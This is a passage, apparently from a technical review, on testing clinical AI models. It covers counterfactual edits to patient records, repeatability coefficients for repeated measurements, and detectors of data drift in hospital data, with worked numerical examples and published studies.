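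Accuracy with the evidence only minus accuracy with the question only shows how much the decisive measurements help when the model doesn't have to search for them. Accuracy with the full series minus accuracy with the evidence removed shows how much the model depended on those measurements. If a model scored 60% with the evidence only, 30% with the question only, 70% with the full series and 35% with the evidence removed, the differences would be 30 and 35 points. Both differences were small for most of the model families the researchers compared.

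The paper's explanation is that models often fail to find the evidence in a long, patchy record. But the first difference was small, which means they made little use of the evidence even when given nothing else. Qwen3.5 was an exception on the summary task, where its accuracy rose when it was given only the evidence and fell when the evidence was missing. Models may use evidence more easily when it comes as text. On the drug-label questions in *FDARxBench*, supplying only the decisive passages raised accuracy substantially.

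The researchers then edited the measurements. A "causal" edit changed the evidence so that a different option became correct, and an irrelevant edit changed something else.

| Model family | Causal flip rate | Unchanged under irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.94% | About 25% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.12% | 11.5% |
| ITFormer | 0.31% | About 25% |
| Forecasting models | 1.14% | About 25% |

The paper does not define either measure exactly. The two cannot both be simple rates of change, because a model that keeps its answer only 25% of the time after an irrelevant edit would be unlikely to keep it 99% of the time after a causal one.

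The figures make more sense if both measures count only the cases in which the model was right before and after the edit. A model that ignored the measurements and was right a quarter of the time would then score 25% on irrelevant edits but zero on causal edits, because its answer would stay the same when the correct option changed. A model that guessed at random would score about 6% on both. On this reading, the rate of less than 1.2% quoted earlier is the rate of correct changes, and the models may have changed their answers more often than that.

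Another experiment shows that some models do react to the record, but to the wrong parts of it. The researchers kept the decisive measurements and deleted others. Forecasting models they had adapted to answer questions switched their answers in 54.6% of cases, and in 28.5% the switch turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Qwen3.6 switched in 32.2% of cases. Average accuracy changed only slightly because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

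Shuffling the measurements without changing their timestamps should also make no difference, because a reader could put them back in order. But it reduced Qwen3.6's accuracy by 5.5%. Of all the tasks, accuracy fell most on summaries, by 15.7%.

These experiments provide little evidence about stronger models. All four model families in the edit test scored close to 25% on the full benchmark, and few of a guessing model's correct answers depend on the evidence. The edit test did not include GPT-5.4 mini or Kimi 2.6, which clearly did better than chance. The patient-message and exam studies also used models older than the leading systems of 2026, so their error rates may not apply to those systems.

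The benchmark's data contain at least one value that looks wrong. In a sample question in the paper, the correct summary has lactate falling from 532 to 3.4. Elsewhere the benchmark gives lactate in millimoles per litre, and no living patient could have a level of 532 in that unit. The 532 may be the result of a different test filed under the wrong name. Human reviewers had checked the questions by comparing the answer with the record, which might not catch an error in the record itself.

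### Raising the lactate

CLIR-Bench left forecasting and decision questions out of its edit test because its makers could not yet produce reliable new answers for them. If someone edits a patient's lactate from 1.5 to 6, no record exists of what would have happened to that patient. A *directional test* checks only whether the score moves in the right direction, so it doesn't require knowing the correct score. A sepsis score that falls after this edit fails the test.

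The readable pneumonia model described earlier failed this kind of test because its curves showed that changing asthma from "no" to "yes" lowered the predicted risk of death. A neural network has no such curves, so a researcher has to make the edit in many records and compare the scores.

The expected direction needs as much care as the choice of an irrelevant edit. Raising a very low blood glucose is good for a patient and raising a very high one is not, so the test has to state a range. It should also change an existing result and not add one. In the earlier example, staff ordered lactate for 76% of patients with sepsis and 27% of the others. Suppose that the result is normal in 40% of the tested patients with sepsis and 80% of the tested patients without it. The odds of sepsis for a patient with a normal result are then more than four times those for a patient with no test:

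(0.76 × 0.40) / (0.27 × 0.80) ÷ (0.24 / 0.73) = 4.3.

A correct model would therefore raise the score when someone adds a normal lactate to a record that had none. It would seem to fail the test, although it would be interpreting the lactate order correctly.

### Impossible patients

Changing one variable alone can produce a record that no patient could have. The acidity of the blood (pH), its bicarbonate and its carbon dioxide pressure are linked by the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation:

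pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure)).

With a bicarbonate of 24 and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40, the pH is 7.40. If a researcher changes only the pH to 7.10, the record contradicts itself, because at that carbon dioxide pressure the bicarbonate would have to be 12. Lowering the systolic blood pressure from 120 to 60 while leaving the diastolic at 80 also creates a contradiction, because systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two.

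If an edited record looks like nothing in the training data, training did not determine how the model should handle it. A sensible score may then be luck, and a strange one may reveal a fault that no real patient would trigger. Raising only the lactate value creates a milder form of this problem. A high lactate usually comes with a lower bicarbonate, and staff usually respond with fluids and a repeat test. A record with a lactate of 8, otherwise normal blood chemistry and no response from staff is possible but very unusual.

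Editing related values together makes the edited patient more believable, but the test no longer shows which value the model responded to. Someone also has to decide how much to change each value. Small edits are safer because they stay closer to real records, and a researcher can look for real patients who resemble the edited one before trusting the result.

### Reversing the order of two scans

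Radiologists often compare a new chest X-ray with the previous one and report whether a finding is better, worse or stable. If a model compares the images properly, swapping them should change its answer from "worse" to "better" and leave "stable" unchanged. *CoCa-CXR* (2025) likewise used a language model to reverse the comparisons in written reports, so that "new" fluid in the lungs became fluid that had "resolved".

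*Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (Ko, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to pairs of X-rays that radiologists had labelled for five findings, including pneumonia and a collapsed lung. The table shows the accuracy of one model, BioViL-T, averaged with equal weight over the three possible answers.

| Version of BioViL-T | Correct order | Reversed order | Right both ways |
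|---|---|---|---|
| Without training on labelled pairs | 37.4% | 38.4% | 11.8% |
| With training on labelled pairs | 60.1% | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| With added training on reversed pairs | 64.1% | 63.7% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time in each order and 11% of the time in both, so the first version was barely better than guessing. The second version gave the right answer for 60% of the pairs when the images were in the correct order, but for only 42% in both orders.

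A model that answered "stable" every time, without looking at either image, would score 33% in all three columns and beat the first version on the strictest measure. Ko and colleagues found that rewarding consistency under reversal from the start of training could lead a model to call everything stable, so they began with ordinary training and added the reversed pairs later.

The third version was trained on the kind of edit the test uses, so its better score on reversed pairs is not surprising. Its gain on pairs in the correct order is stronger evidence that the training helped, because radiologists would give the model images in that order. This gain was larger on images from a separate hospital, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 66.1%.

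The test assumes that recovery looks like deterioration in reverse, which Ko and colleagues note is only roughly true. Fluid around the lung can grow and shrink in much the same way, but scarring rarely disappears. A reversed pair can also show something impossible, as an edited blood test can. If a patient had heart surgery between the two scans, the reversed pair shows the wires in the breastbone vanishing, and a model that has learned to detect such changes could infer the true order without comparing the lungs.

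## Repeated measurements of an unchanged patient

Besides testing how a model responds to deliberate edits to a record, evaluators can repeat a measurement to see how much the output varies when the patient's disease has stayed the same. An overnight rise in the output from 0.20 to 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing how large that variation usually is.

### Where a change in output comes from

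The difference between two scores can have five sources: a change in the disease, biological fluctuation, acquisition noise, model randomness and a change of model version. Different kinds of repeat isolate different sources. Biological fluctuation is the normal rise and fall of measures such as heart rate and blood pressure in someone whose disease is stable. Acquisition noise comes from taking the measurement, for example from the angle of a camera or the position of an electrode.

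| Repeat | What can make the outputs differ |
|---|---|
| Run the same stored input again through the same version | Model randomness |
| Take a second scan or reading at the same visit | Acquisition noise and model randomness |
| Measure a stable patient again days or weeks later | Biological fluctuation, acquisition noise and model randomness |
| Run old inputs through the new version | The version change, plus any model randomness |

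No repeat isolates a change in the disease. Researchers infer one when a difference is too large for the other sources to explain.

If the sources of random variation are independent, their variances add, so researchers can separate them by subtraction. Suppose a model always returns the same score for the same input. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 when staff repeat the measurement at one visit, and 0.05 when they repeat it weeks apart in stable patients. Biological fluctuation then has a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04.

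The sources of variation overlap. Breathing and heartbeat alter a reading within seconds, so some of the difference between two scans at the same visit is biological. Over long intervals the disease may also change. In *Applicability of Oculomics for Individual Risk Prediction*, Engelmann, Moukaddem and colleagues (2024) compared eye photographs taken in quick succession with photographs of glaucoma patients taken about 18 months apart. They treat the agreement over 18 months as a pessimistic estimate of repeatability, because the patients' blood vessels could have changed.

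### The repeatability coefficient

Let s be the within-patient standard deviation, which is how much repeated scores for one unchanged patient vary around their average. A difference between two scores contains two independent errors, so its standard deviation is √2 × s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The repeatability coefficient is therefore

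1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77 × s.

How to interpret the patient's 0.15 rise in score depends on s. If s is 0.05, the coefficient is 0.139, and the rise exceeds it. If s is 0.08, the coefficient is 0.222, and the rise is within the range expected for an unchanged patient. Both values of s are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.

To estimate s, researchers measure many patients twice, average the squared differences, halve the result and take the square root. *Effects of Acute Mental Stress on Choroidal Thickness* reports how much deep-learning measurements differed between two eye scans from one session. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.0 micrometres for the thickness of the central retina and 6.1 for the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind it. Multiplying by 1.96 gives limits of 3.9 and 12.0 micrometres, so a change of 5 micrometres would exceed the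 limit for the retina but not for the choroid.

Small studies estimate s imprecisely. If 30 patients measured twice give an s of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for s is about 0.04 to 0.067, which puts the coefficient between 0.11 and 0.19. The example's rise of 0.15 falls inside that range, so a study of this size could not show whether the rise exceeds the coefficient.

Even a limit that is known exactly produces false alarms. If a hospital compares evening and morning scores for 200 unchanged patients, about ten differences will exceed the limit by chance, and about half of those will be rises. A single large rise among hundreds of patients is therefore weaker evidence of real change than the same rise in a patient whom a nurse already had reason to watch.

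### The reference change value

Laboratory medicine uses a similar limit, the reference change value, to decide whether two blood results from one patient really differ. It treats the error of the laboratory method and the patient's normal fluctuation separately, and expresses each as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²),

where CVa is the analytical variation and CVi is the variation within a stable person. Suppose that these are 3% and 5% for creatinine. The reference change value is then 16%. A rise from 80 to 90 micromoles per litre, or 12.5%, is within the limit, while a rise to 95, or 19%, exceeds it.

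The limit has to cover every source of variation between the two results. A repeatability coefficient from scans taken minutes apart leaves out most biological fluctuation, so it is too small for comparing scores from different weeks.

Percentage changes suit blood tests whose error grows with the level, but not probabilities, because the percentage depends on which outcome is described. A rise in risk from 0.02 to 0.03 is a 50% increase, but the same change is a fall of about 1% in the chance of staying well, from 0.98 to 0.97.

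### Why noise depends on the score

Many models add up the evidence as log-odds and then convert the total into a probability p. A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.50 and about 0.05 when p is 0.05. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the log-odds therefore moves a score of 0.50 by about 0.075 and a score of 0.05 by about 0.014. A single repeatability coefficient for all patients would be too strict in the middle of the scale and too lenient at the ends.

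The choice of scale can determine whether the rise from 0.20 to 0.35 exceeds the limit. With the same noise of 0.3 in the log-odds, the standard deviation at a score of 0.20 is 0.048, which gives a limit of 0.133, and the rise exceeds it. But this limit ignores the increase in noise as the score moves towards 0.50. In log-odds, the rise is 0.77, which is within the limit of 0.83. If the noise is constant in log-odds, the log-odds calculation is the right one, and the morning score would have to pass 0.365 to exceed the limit.

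### What averaging achieves

Averaging n independent repeats divides the standard deviation by √n. If a single reading has a standard deviation s of 0.08 and staff take four readings in the evening and four in the morning, the standard deviation of each average is 0.04 and the limit falls from 0.222 to 0.111. A rise of 0.15 between the two averages would then exceed the limit.

Averaging reduces only the noise that varies between the repeats. Running one photograph through a model 100 times does not remove the error from a bad camera angle. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.03 from acquisition and 0.04 from biology, averaging four scans per visit lowers the total only from 0.050 to 0.043. Even unlimited scans would leave the 0.04 from biology, because they would all show the patient on the same day.

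### Two photographs of one cervix

Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, give an example of acquisition noise. A neural network scored two photographs of one patient's precancerous cervix, taken at the same visit, on a scale from 0 for normal to 1 for precancer. It gave one photograph 0.01 and the other 0.98, and either score alone would have looked confident.

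In the test set, this type of model put a patient's two photographs in different classes 23% of the time. Scores varied most near the boundary between classes. Lemay and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which rewards a network for choosing a class with high certainty and discourages scores near 0.5. A borderline image can therefore get a score at either extreme.

Lemay and colleagues tested a remedy called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers usually turn it off when the network is in use. Lemay and colleagues left it on, ran each image 50 times with different units switched off, and averaged the results. The table shows the effect on models with two classes. The 95% limits of agreement, like the repeatability coefficient, give the range expected to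 contain 95% of the differences between repeats.

| Task | Images compared | Different classes, before and after | Limits of agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical precancer | Two photographs from one session | 23%, 13% | 0.68, 0.33 |
| Knee osteoarthritis | One X-ray and its mirror image | 5%, 2% | 0.27, 0.11 |
| Breast density | Different standard views | 22%, 19% | 0.58, 0.48 |
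| Eye disease in premature babies | Different parts of the retina | 31%, 25% | 0.88, 0.55 |

Only the cervical photographs are straightforward repeat measurements. A mirrored X-ray contains no new acquisition noise. Different views of a breast or retina show different tissue, so some disagreement between the outputs for those views may be justified.

The cervical model's accuracy was 75% with the remedy and 73% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Its scores covered a similar range in both cases, so the improvement in repeatability did not come just from pulling every score towards the middle. Repeatability stopped improving after about 20 runs per image.

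Averaging explains only part of the gain. Networks trained with dropout were already more repeatable than the others when they scored each image once. The method also adds some model randomness, because a new set of 50 runs gives a slightly different average unless the software reuses the same random numbers.

### Repeat photographs of the retina

Some neural networks estimate a person's age from a photograph of the retina, and researchers use the gap between this "retinal age" and the true age as a possible sign of poor health. In *Evaluating the reproducibility of a deep learning algorithm*, Zoellin, Turgut and colleagues (2024) tested one such network on healthy adults. In one group of 41 people, they photographed each eye twice in a session averaging eight minutes. In another group, they took the photographs one to 14 days apart.

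| | Same session | 1–14 days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Image pairs | 81 | 38 |
| Average difference, in years | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Largest difference, in years | 19 | 9.2 |
| Repeatability coefficient, in years (calculated from the published averages and spreads) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A person's retinal age would therefore have to change by six or seven years before a single pair of photographs gave good evidence of a real change.

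The coefficient should be larger for photographs taken days apart, because their differences reflect biological fluctuation as well as everything that varies within a session. Here it is smaller, so subtracting the same-session variance from the days-apart variance would give a negative value for the biological part. The groups contained different people, and a few extreme pairs strongly influence the same-session coefficient. Image selection also differed, since the researchers excluded 25 photographs for poor quality from the two-visit group and two from the same-session group. Separating the sources of noise requires measuring the same patients in every design.

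The intraclass correlation, which many repeat studies report, ranks the groups the opposite way. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between people, so it rises when the people are more varied. The group photographed in one session ranged in age from 22 to 59, and the other only from 45 to 65. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean one person's score is steady enough to track.

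Much of the noise probably came from the photographs. In the half of same-session pairs most alike in colourfulness, the average difference was 1.1 years instead of 2.1. Some outputs are far more sensitive to such noise than others. *Evaluating the Impact of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Metrics on Retest Reliability* examined 76 measurements that one program extracts from a retinal photograph, and found intraclass correlations between visits ranging from 0.31 to 0.99. A repeat study of one output therefore doesn't show whether another is reliable, even if both come from the same software.

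Very small repeat studies establish little. In *Deep Learning for Diagnosis of Choroideremia and USH2A-Associated Rod–Cone Dystrophy*, seven eyes had repeated scans, and one of three classifiers gave each eye the same diagnosis across its scans. That result is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 35%.

### Repeat ECGs

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually for ten seconds. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, often comes and goes, so a short recording can miss it. A program in a commercial Japanese ECG machine estimates from a recording made during normal rhythm whether the patient has already had atrial fibrillation, and reports one of four levels, from low to high.

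Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, first reran the program on 60 stored recordings. Every result was identical, so model randomness cannot explain any later difference. They then compared new recordings from the same people.

| Change in risk level | Within 4 minutes (149 people) | About 15 minutes apart (30 people) |
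|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% |
| One level | 46% | 30% |
| Two levels | 5% | 10% |
| Three levels | 0% | 3% |

Half of the patients received a different answer within four minutes, even though a patient's history of atrial fibrillation can't change in that time without a new episode. The results were similar after the researchers excluded patients for whom the manufacturer does not recommend the program. Changes of level, like flips, record only movements across a boundary, so these figures do not give a repeatability coefficient.

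Hamada and colleagues also moved the electrodes and concluded that shifting those on the chest affected the result, but the comparison with an ordinary repeat makes this less certain. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.47 when the chest electrodes were one rib space too high and 0.33 when they were one too low. It was also 0.47 when the electrodes were in the standard position both times, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.77. With 30 participants, the experiment cannot clearly separate the effect of misplaced electrodes from the variation that occurs anyway.

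ECGs taken close together usually look the same to clinicians. In *Clinical added value of triplicate electrocardiograms*, clinicians reviewed 505 sets of three ECGs, each set taken within ten minutes, and noted a change in only four sets. They were looking for visible abnormalities, not estimating the risk of a hidden condition, so the two error rates are not comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that the program responds to differences that clinicians would not notice or consider important.

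A language model can give different answers when rerun on the same stored ECG. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* ran five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, five times each on ECG questions and reported accuracy separately from agreement between runs. Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in agreement. One might always be right on 80% of the ECGs and always wrong on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of being right on each ECG in every run. Taking the majority answer from several runs would improve accuracy only for the second model.

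### The same X-rays a month apart

In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to look for fractures in 300 X-rays, half of which showed one. They submitted the images in December 2025 and again in January 2026, with the same instructions each time.

| Model | Accuracy, December | Accuracy, January | Reported number of changed decisions |
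|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 83.0% | 77.8% | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.7% | 73.6% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 54.9% | 32 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision on about one image in ten and became more accurate. Of its 32 reported changes, 19 were from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong. But its F1 score, which combines the share of fractures found with the share of reported fractures that are real, fell from 60.2% to 47.1%.

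These figures are inconsistent. A net gain of six correct answers on 300 images would raise accuracy by 2 points, not 8.6. In December, Claude reported a fracture on 255 images, including 133 of the 150 normal ones. If its January accuracy and F1 score are correct, it reported a fracture on only about 105 images that month, so about 150 decisions must have changed. The other two models' figures have similar problems. None of the January accuracies equals a whole number of images out of 300, so some answers may be missing. The study is reasonable evidence that the answers were unstable, but the true rate of change could be much higher than one in ten.

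The study also cannot show why the answers changed. Aydogan and colleagues used the public websites, where an outsider cannot tell a silent update from randomness. The named versions stayed the same throughout, but the models could still have been updated. Submitting each image several times in both months would have helped separate the two explanations. If answers varied as much within December as between December and January, randomness alone could account for the difference.

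### Refitting the same model

A model's score for a patient also depends on chance events during training. Statisticians study this with the bootstrap. They draw 5,000 patients at random from a training set of 5,000, allowing repeats, and fit a model to that sample. They do this a few hundred times and compare the scores the resulting models give the same patient.

Two fits of a model can give the same average risk but different risks for individual patients. One might give patient A a risk of 0.10 and patient B 0.30, while the other gives the reverse. Both average 0.20, and over thousands of patients both may have the same AUROC and calibration. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Riley and colleagues as a sign of renewed interest in this problem.

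Miller and Blume propose two measures of instability across refits. One is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's scores. The other is the share of pairs of refits that disagree about whether the patient is above the treatment threshold. If 30 of 100 refits put a patient above it and 70 below, 2,100 (30 × 70) of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, or 42%. As with flips, a wide range affects the decision only if it includes the threshold.

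Miller and Blume also predicted death within 30 days in GUSTO-I, a heart-attack dataset. As in their simulations, the neural networks' scores for individuals were much less stable than those of logistic regression, particularly near the thresholds that matter for treatment. One reason is the networks' size. The larger network in the simulations had 33,841 parameters, while the simplest regression had six. Standard logistic regression software finds essentially one best solution for a given dataset, but a large network has many solutions that fit about equally well, and the random starting point influences which one training reaches.

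Refitting studies show how much of a patient's score depended on chance and how far it may move when the hospital next retrains the model. The variation they measure cannot make a frozen model's score rise overnight. One way to reduce this variation is bagging, which averages the scores of many refitted models. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation* instead builds stability into the training of a single model, partly because one model is easier to interpret than many.

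### When the version changes

QRISK estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018) write in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* that it is updated yearly and that statins are considered for people whose risk is above 10%. They point out that an update abruptly changes patients' calculated risks but not their actual outcomes. Someone's calculated risk could go from 9.6% to 10.4%, making them a candidate for statins, without any change in their health.

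A hospital can measure the jump by running old inputs through the new version. Suppose the hospital in the overnight example installed an update at midnight, and staff later ran both versions on both records.

| | Evening record | Morning record |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| New version | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The patient's chart shows a rise of 0.15 from the old version's evening score to the new version's morning score, and most of that rise came from the update. On the evening record, the new version scores 0.09 higher than the old one, which leaves 0.06 for the night's new data. On the morning record, it scores 0.11 higher, which leaves 0.04. The two splits differ because the new version responds more strongly to the new data.

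How an update changes patients' scores depends on the kind of update. The simplest method that Jenkins and colleagues describe changes only the model's intercept, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. If that number is 1.35, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.25 and a score of 0.35 becomes 0.42, but patients stay in the same order. Another method also rescales all the coefficients by the same factor, which normally preserves the order. Re-estimating individual coefficients or adding new predictors can change the order, so two patients with the same old score may receive different new ones.

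Continuous updating replaces one large jump with many small ones. Some methods use a forgetting factor, which gradually reduces the weight of old data. With a factor of 0.99, which one study in the review used, data lose half their weight after about 69 updates. Patients would see smoother scores, but a hospital would find it harder to explain a change, because it would need to store every version of the model to rerun an old record. Jenkins and colleagues also found little research on how to validate models that keep changing.

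### Repeatable errors and small real changes

A model's outputs can be repeatable but consistently wrong. Among Lemay and colleagues' cervical models that sorted images into three grades, the one with the narrowest limits of agreement (0.16) had the lowest accuracy (43%), while the most accurate reached 52% with limits of 0.22. The retinal-age network tended to overestimate the age of younger people and underestimate that of older ones. Averaging more photographs would make those estimates steadier but would not remove the bias.

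Conversely, noise can hide a real change. Suppose s is 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.139. If a patient's true risk rises by 0.10, the observed increase will exceed the limit only about 29% of the time. A difference within the limit therefore does not show that the patient is stable.

The patients in repeat studies may also differ from those whose scores matter most. Zoellin and colleagues tested healthy people. In the ECG study, results tended to vary more in patients with high levels of a blood marker of heart strain, although only 28 of the 149 patients had that blood test on the same day. If noise increases with illness, a limit based on healthy volunteers would be too low for sick patients, and too much of their noise would count as real change. Measuring the noise in very sick patients is difficult because their condition can change between two readings.

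## Drift detectors tested on simulated and historical shifts

Repeated measurements show how much one patient's score varies by chance, whereas a drift detector looks for changes in the hospital's data that affect many patients at once. It measures how much recent records differ from those of a reference period in which the model worked well, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. Most detectors don't use patients' outcomes, so they can run before anyone knows them.

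### Measuring the difference

The population stability index compares the two periods on a single variable. The range of the variable is split into bins, and the index is

Σ(a − e) ln(a/e),

where a is a bin's share of recent patients and e is its share of reference patients. Suppose lactate results were low in 50% of reference patients, intermediate in 30% and high in 20%, and the recent shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

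(0.40 − 0.50) ln(0.40/0.50) + 0 + (0.30 − 0.20) ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063.

A common rule of thumb treats index values below 0.1 as a minor change, but it doesn't account for the number of patients. With 100 patients in each period, chance alone would produce an index of 0.063 or more about one time in five, but it almost never would with 1,000 in each.

An index for one variable also misses changes in how variables combine. If high lactate and low blood pressure used to occur in the same patients and now occur in different ones, neither variable's index needs to move. Two-sample tests on learned features can detect such changes. A neural network converts each record or image into a list of numbers, its features, and the test compares the two groups of lists. A widely used measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

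average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the recent group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To test whether that is large, the software shuffles all the records into two random groups and recalculates, perhaps 999 times. If nine of the shuffles give a result of at least 0.12, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01.

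Developers can run the same test on the model's outputs instead of its inputs. This ignores changes in data that the model doesn't use, and it needs no access to the inside of the model.

A cumulative-sum chart is designed to detect small, persistent changes. Suppose a model normally triggers alerts for 10% of patients each week, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The chart keeps a running total of each week's rate minus 11%, and the total is reset to zero if it would become negative. Starting from zero, weekly rates of 13%, 14%, 12% and 14% bring the total to 2, 5, 6 and 9. With a limit of 8, the alarm comes in the fourth week, although no week's rate was three standard deviations above normal. Guan and colleagues describe the use of such a chart on a series of MMD values in a study of COVID-19 audio recordings.

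### Shifts in past hospital data

COVID-19 gave researchers a real shift with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They used a frozen network to check each image for 14 findings. They then compared samples of 500 images from different months, using MMD on the image features and the network's outputs.

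The detector signalled the start and end of the first wave, each with a delay. The network's average AUROC barely changed, but COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so this does not show that the network was safe to use on COVID-19 patients. Software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could also have affected the labels.

Kore and colleagues then simulated shifts by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% with patients over 65. They could not explain the difference, but part of it comes from how common each group already was. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement raised their share by 4.7 points. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so the 30% replacement raised theirs by only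 11.4 points. Measured by change in share, the detector was about two and a half times as sensitive to young adults as to patients over 65, compared with six times when measured by percentage replaced. Group size does not explain all the differences in sensitivity, since the detector was also more sensitive to inpatients than to outpatients, who were less common.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicted death within two weeks. The study used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector found shifts in age and in where patients came from, but not in sex. Moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones caused a shift, but the reverse move did not.

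Some of the most damaging shifts came from changes in test ordering. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. For patients with nervous system disease, it fell by 0.26 after the BNP change. The researchers examined many diagnosis groups, so the largest falls may partly reflect chance. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

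Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they tested the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole, but with 14-day windows they detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. A long window can dilute a short disruption so much that it goes undetected.

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) tested whether the data alone could give early warning of a change in model performance. The study trained a separate mortality model on each year of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019, covering 239,246 admissions, and tested every model on every year. Models did best on years that used the same version of the diagnosis codes as their training year. The codes changed from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015. An algorithm that grouped years by their data split them at 2014/2015, and one that grouped them by a model's recall split them at 2013/2014.

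Fernández-Narro reports that the groupings agreed more than chance would explain, with most p-values between 0.02 and 0.03. That test treats the 12 years as interchangeable, but neighbouring years resemble each other. If each algorithm cut the series at one random point, the two cuts would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The change of codes makes a real link plausible, but the p-values add little evidence for it. Anonymisation also leaves each admission's year uncertain by up to one year, although the conclusions held with three-year groups. Fernández-Narro did not test whether a detector running in 2014 would have given a warning, since the algorithms used all 12 years at once.

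### Alarms about harmless changes

A large shift in the data may have no effect on accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classifier on slides from two outside sites. Images from both sites differed greatly from the familiar ones, but performance fell substantially at only one. We cannot tell from the size of a shift whether it moved cases closer to the classifier's boundary between tumour and normal tissue.

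Some changes to a model's internal features cannot affect its output. For example, if a score is 2 × A − B, raising A by 1 and B by 2 leaves it unchanged. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made changes of this kind in two chest X-ray networks. A detector that monitored the features raised an alarm in all six tests, even though the networks' performance was unaffected. A detector that monitored the outputs raised none.

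They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened, while the feature measures did no better than assuming average harm every time. But when harm was measured as a loss of AUROC, a feature measure was the best guide. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of failure matters before choosing a detector. Neither network reached the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had set, so the exact alarm rates may not apply to better networks.

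*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a detector from a family of methods that track disagreement between models instead of the size of the shift. Under certain assumptions about how the data change, D3M provably detects a fall in performance and raises no alarm when a shift is harmless. Those assumptions matter because some failures don't show up in unlabelled data.

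### When the inputs stay the same

Suppose the event for model A's 1,000 ward patients is transfer to intensive care. The hospital opens more intensive-care beds, and doctors begin to transfer patients they would previously have kept on the ward. The next 1,000 patients have the same findings as the last 1,000, so P(x) is unchanged.

| Score | Patients, before and after | Events before | Events after | Observed rate after |
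|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 56 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 30% |
| 0.35 | 100 | 35 | 50 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 166 | 16.6% |

The population stability index is zero for every input and for the score, and a two-sample test has no difference to detect. The model still predicts 110 events, but 166 occur. At an alert threshold of 0.30, the number of missed events rises from 75 to 116. Even the AUROC stays at 0.73, because the patients keep almost the same ranking.

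This is concept drift, and no detector that uses only inputs or outputs can find it. Guan and colleagues describe methods that estimate calibration from unlabelled data, but those would also fail here because the unlabelled data are identical before and after the shift. Comparing predictions with outcomes would easily reveal the problem. If the model were still calibrated, the number of events in 1,000 patients would have a standard deviation of about 9, but there are 56 more events than predicted.

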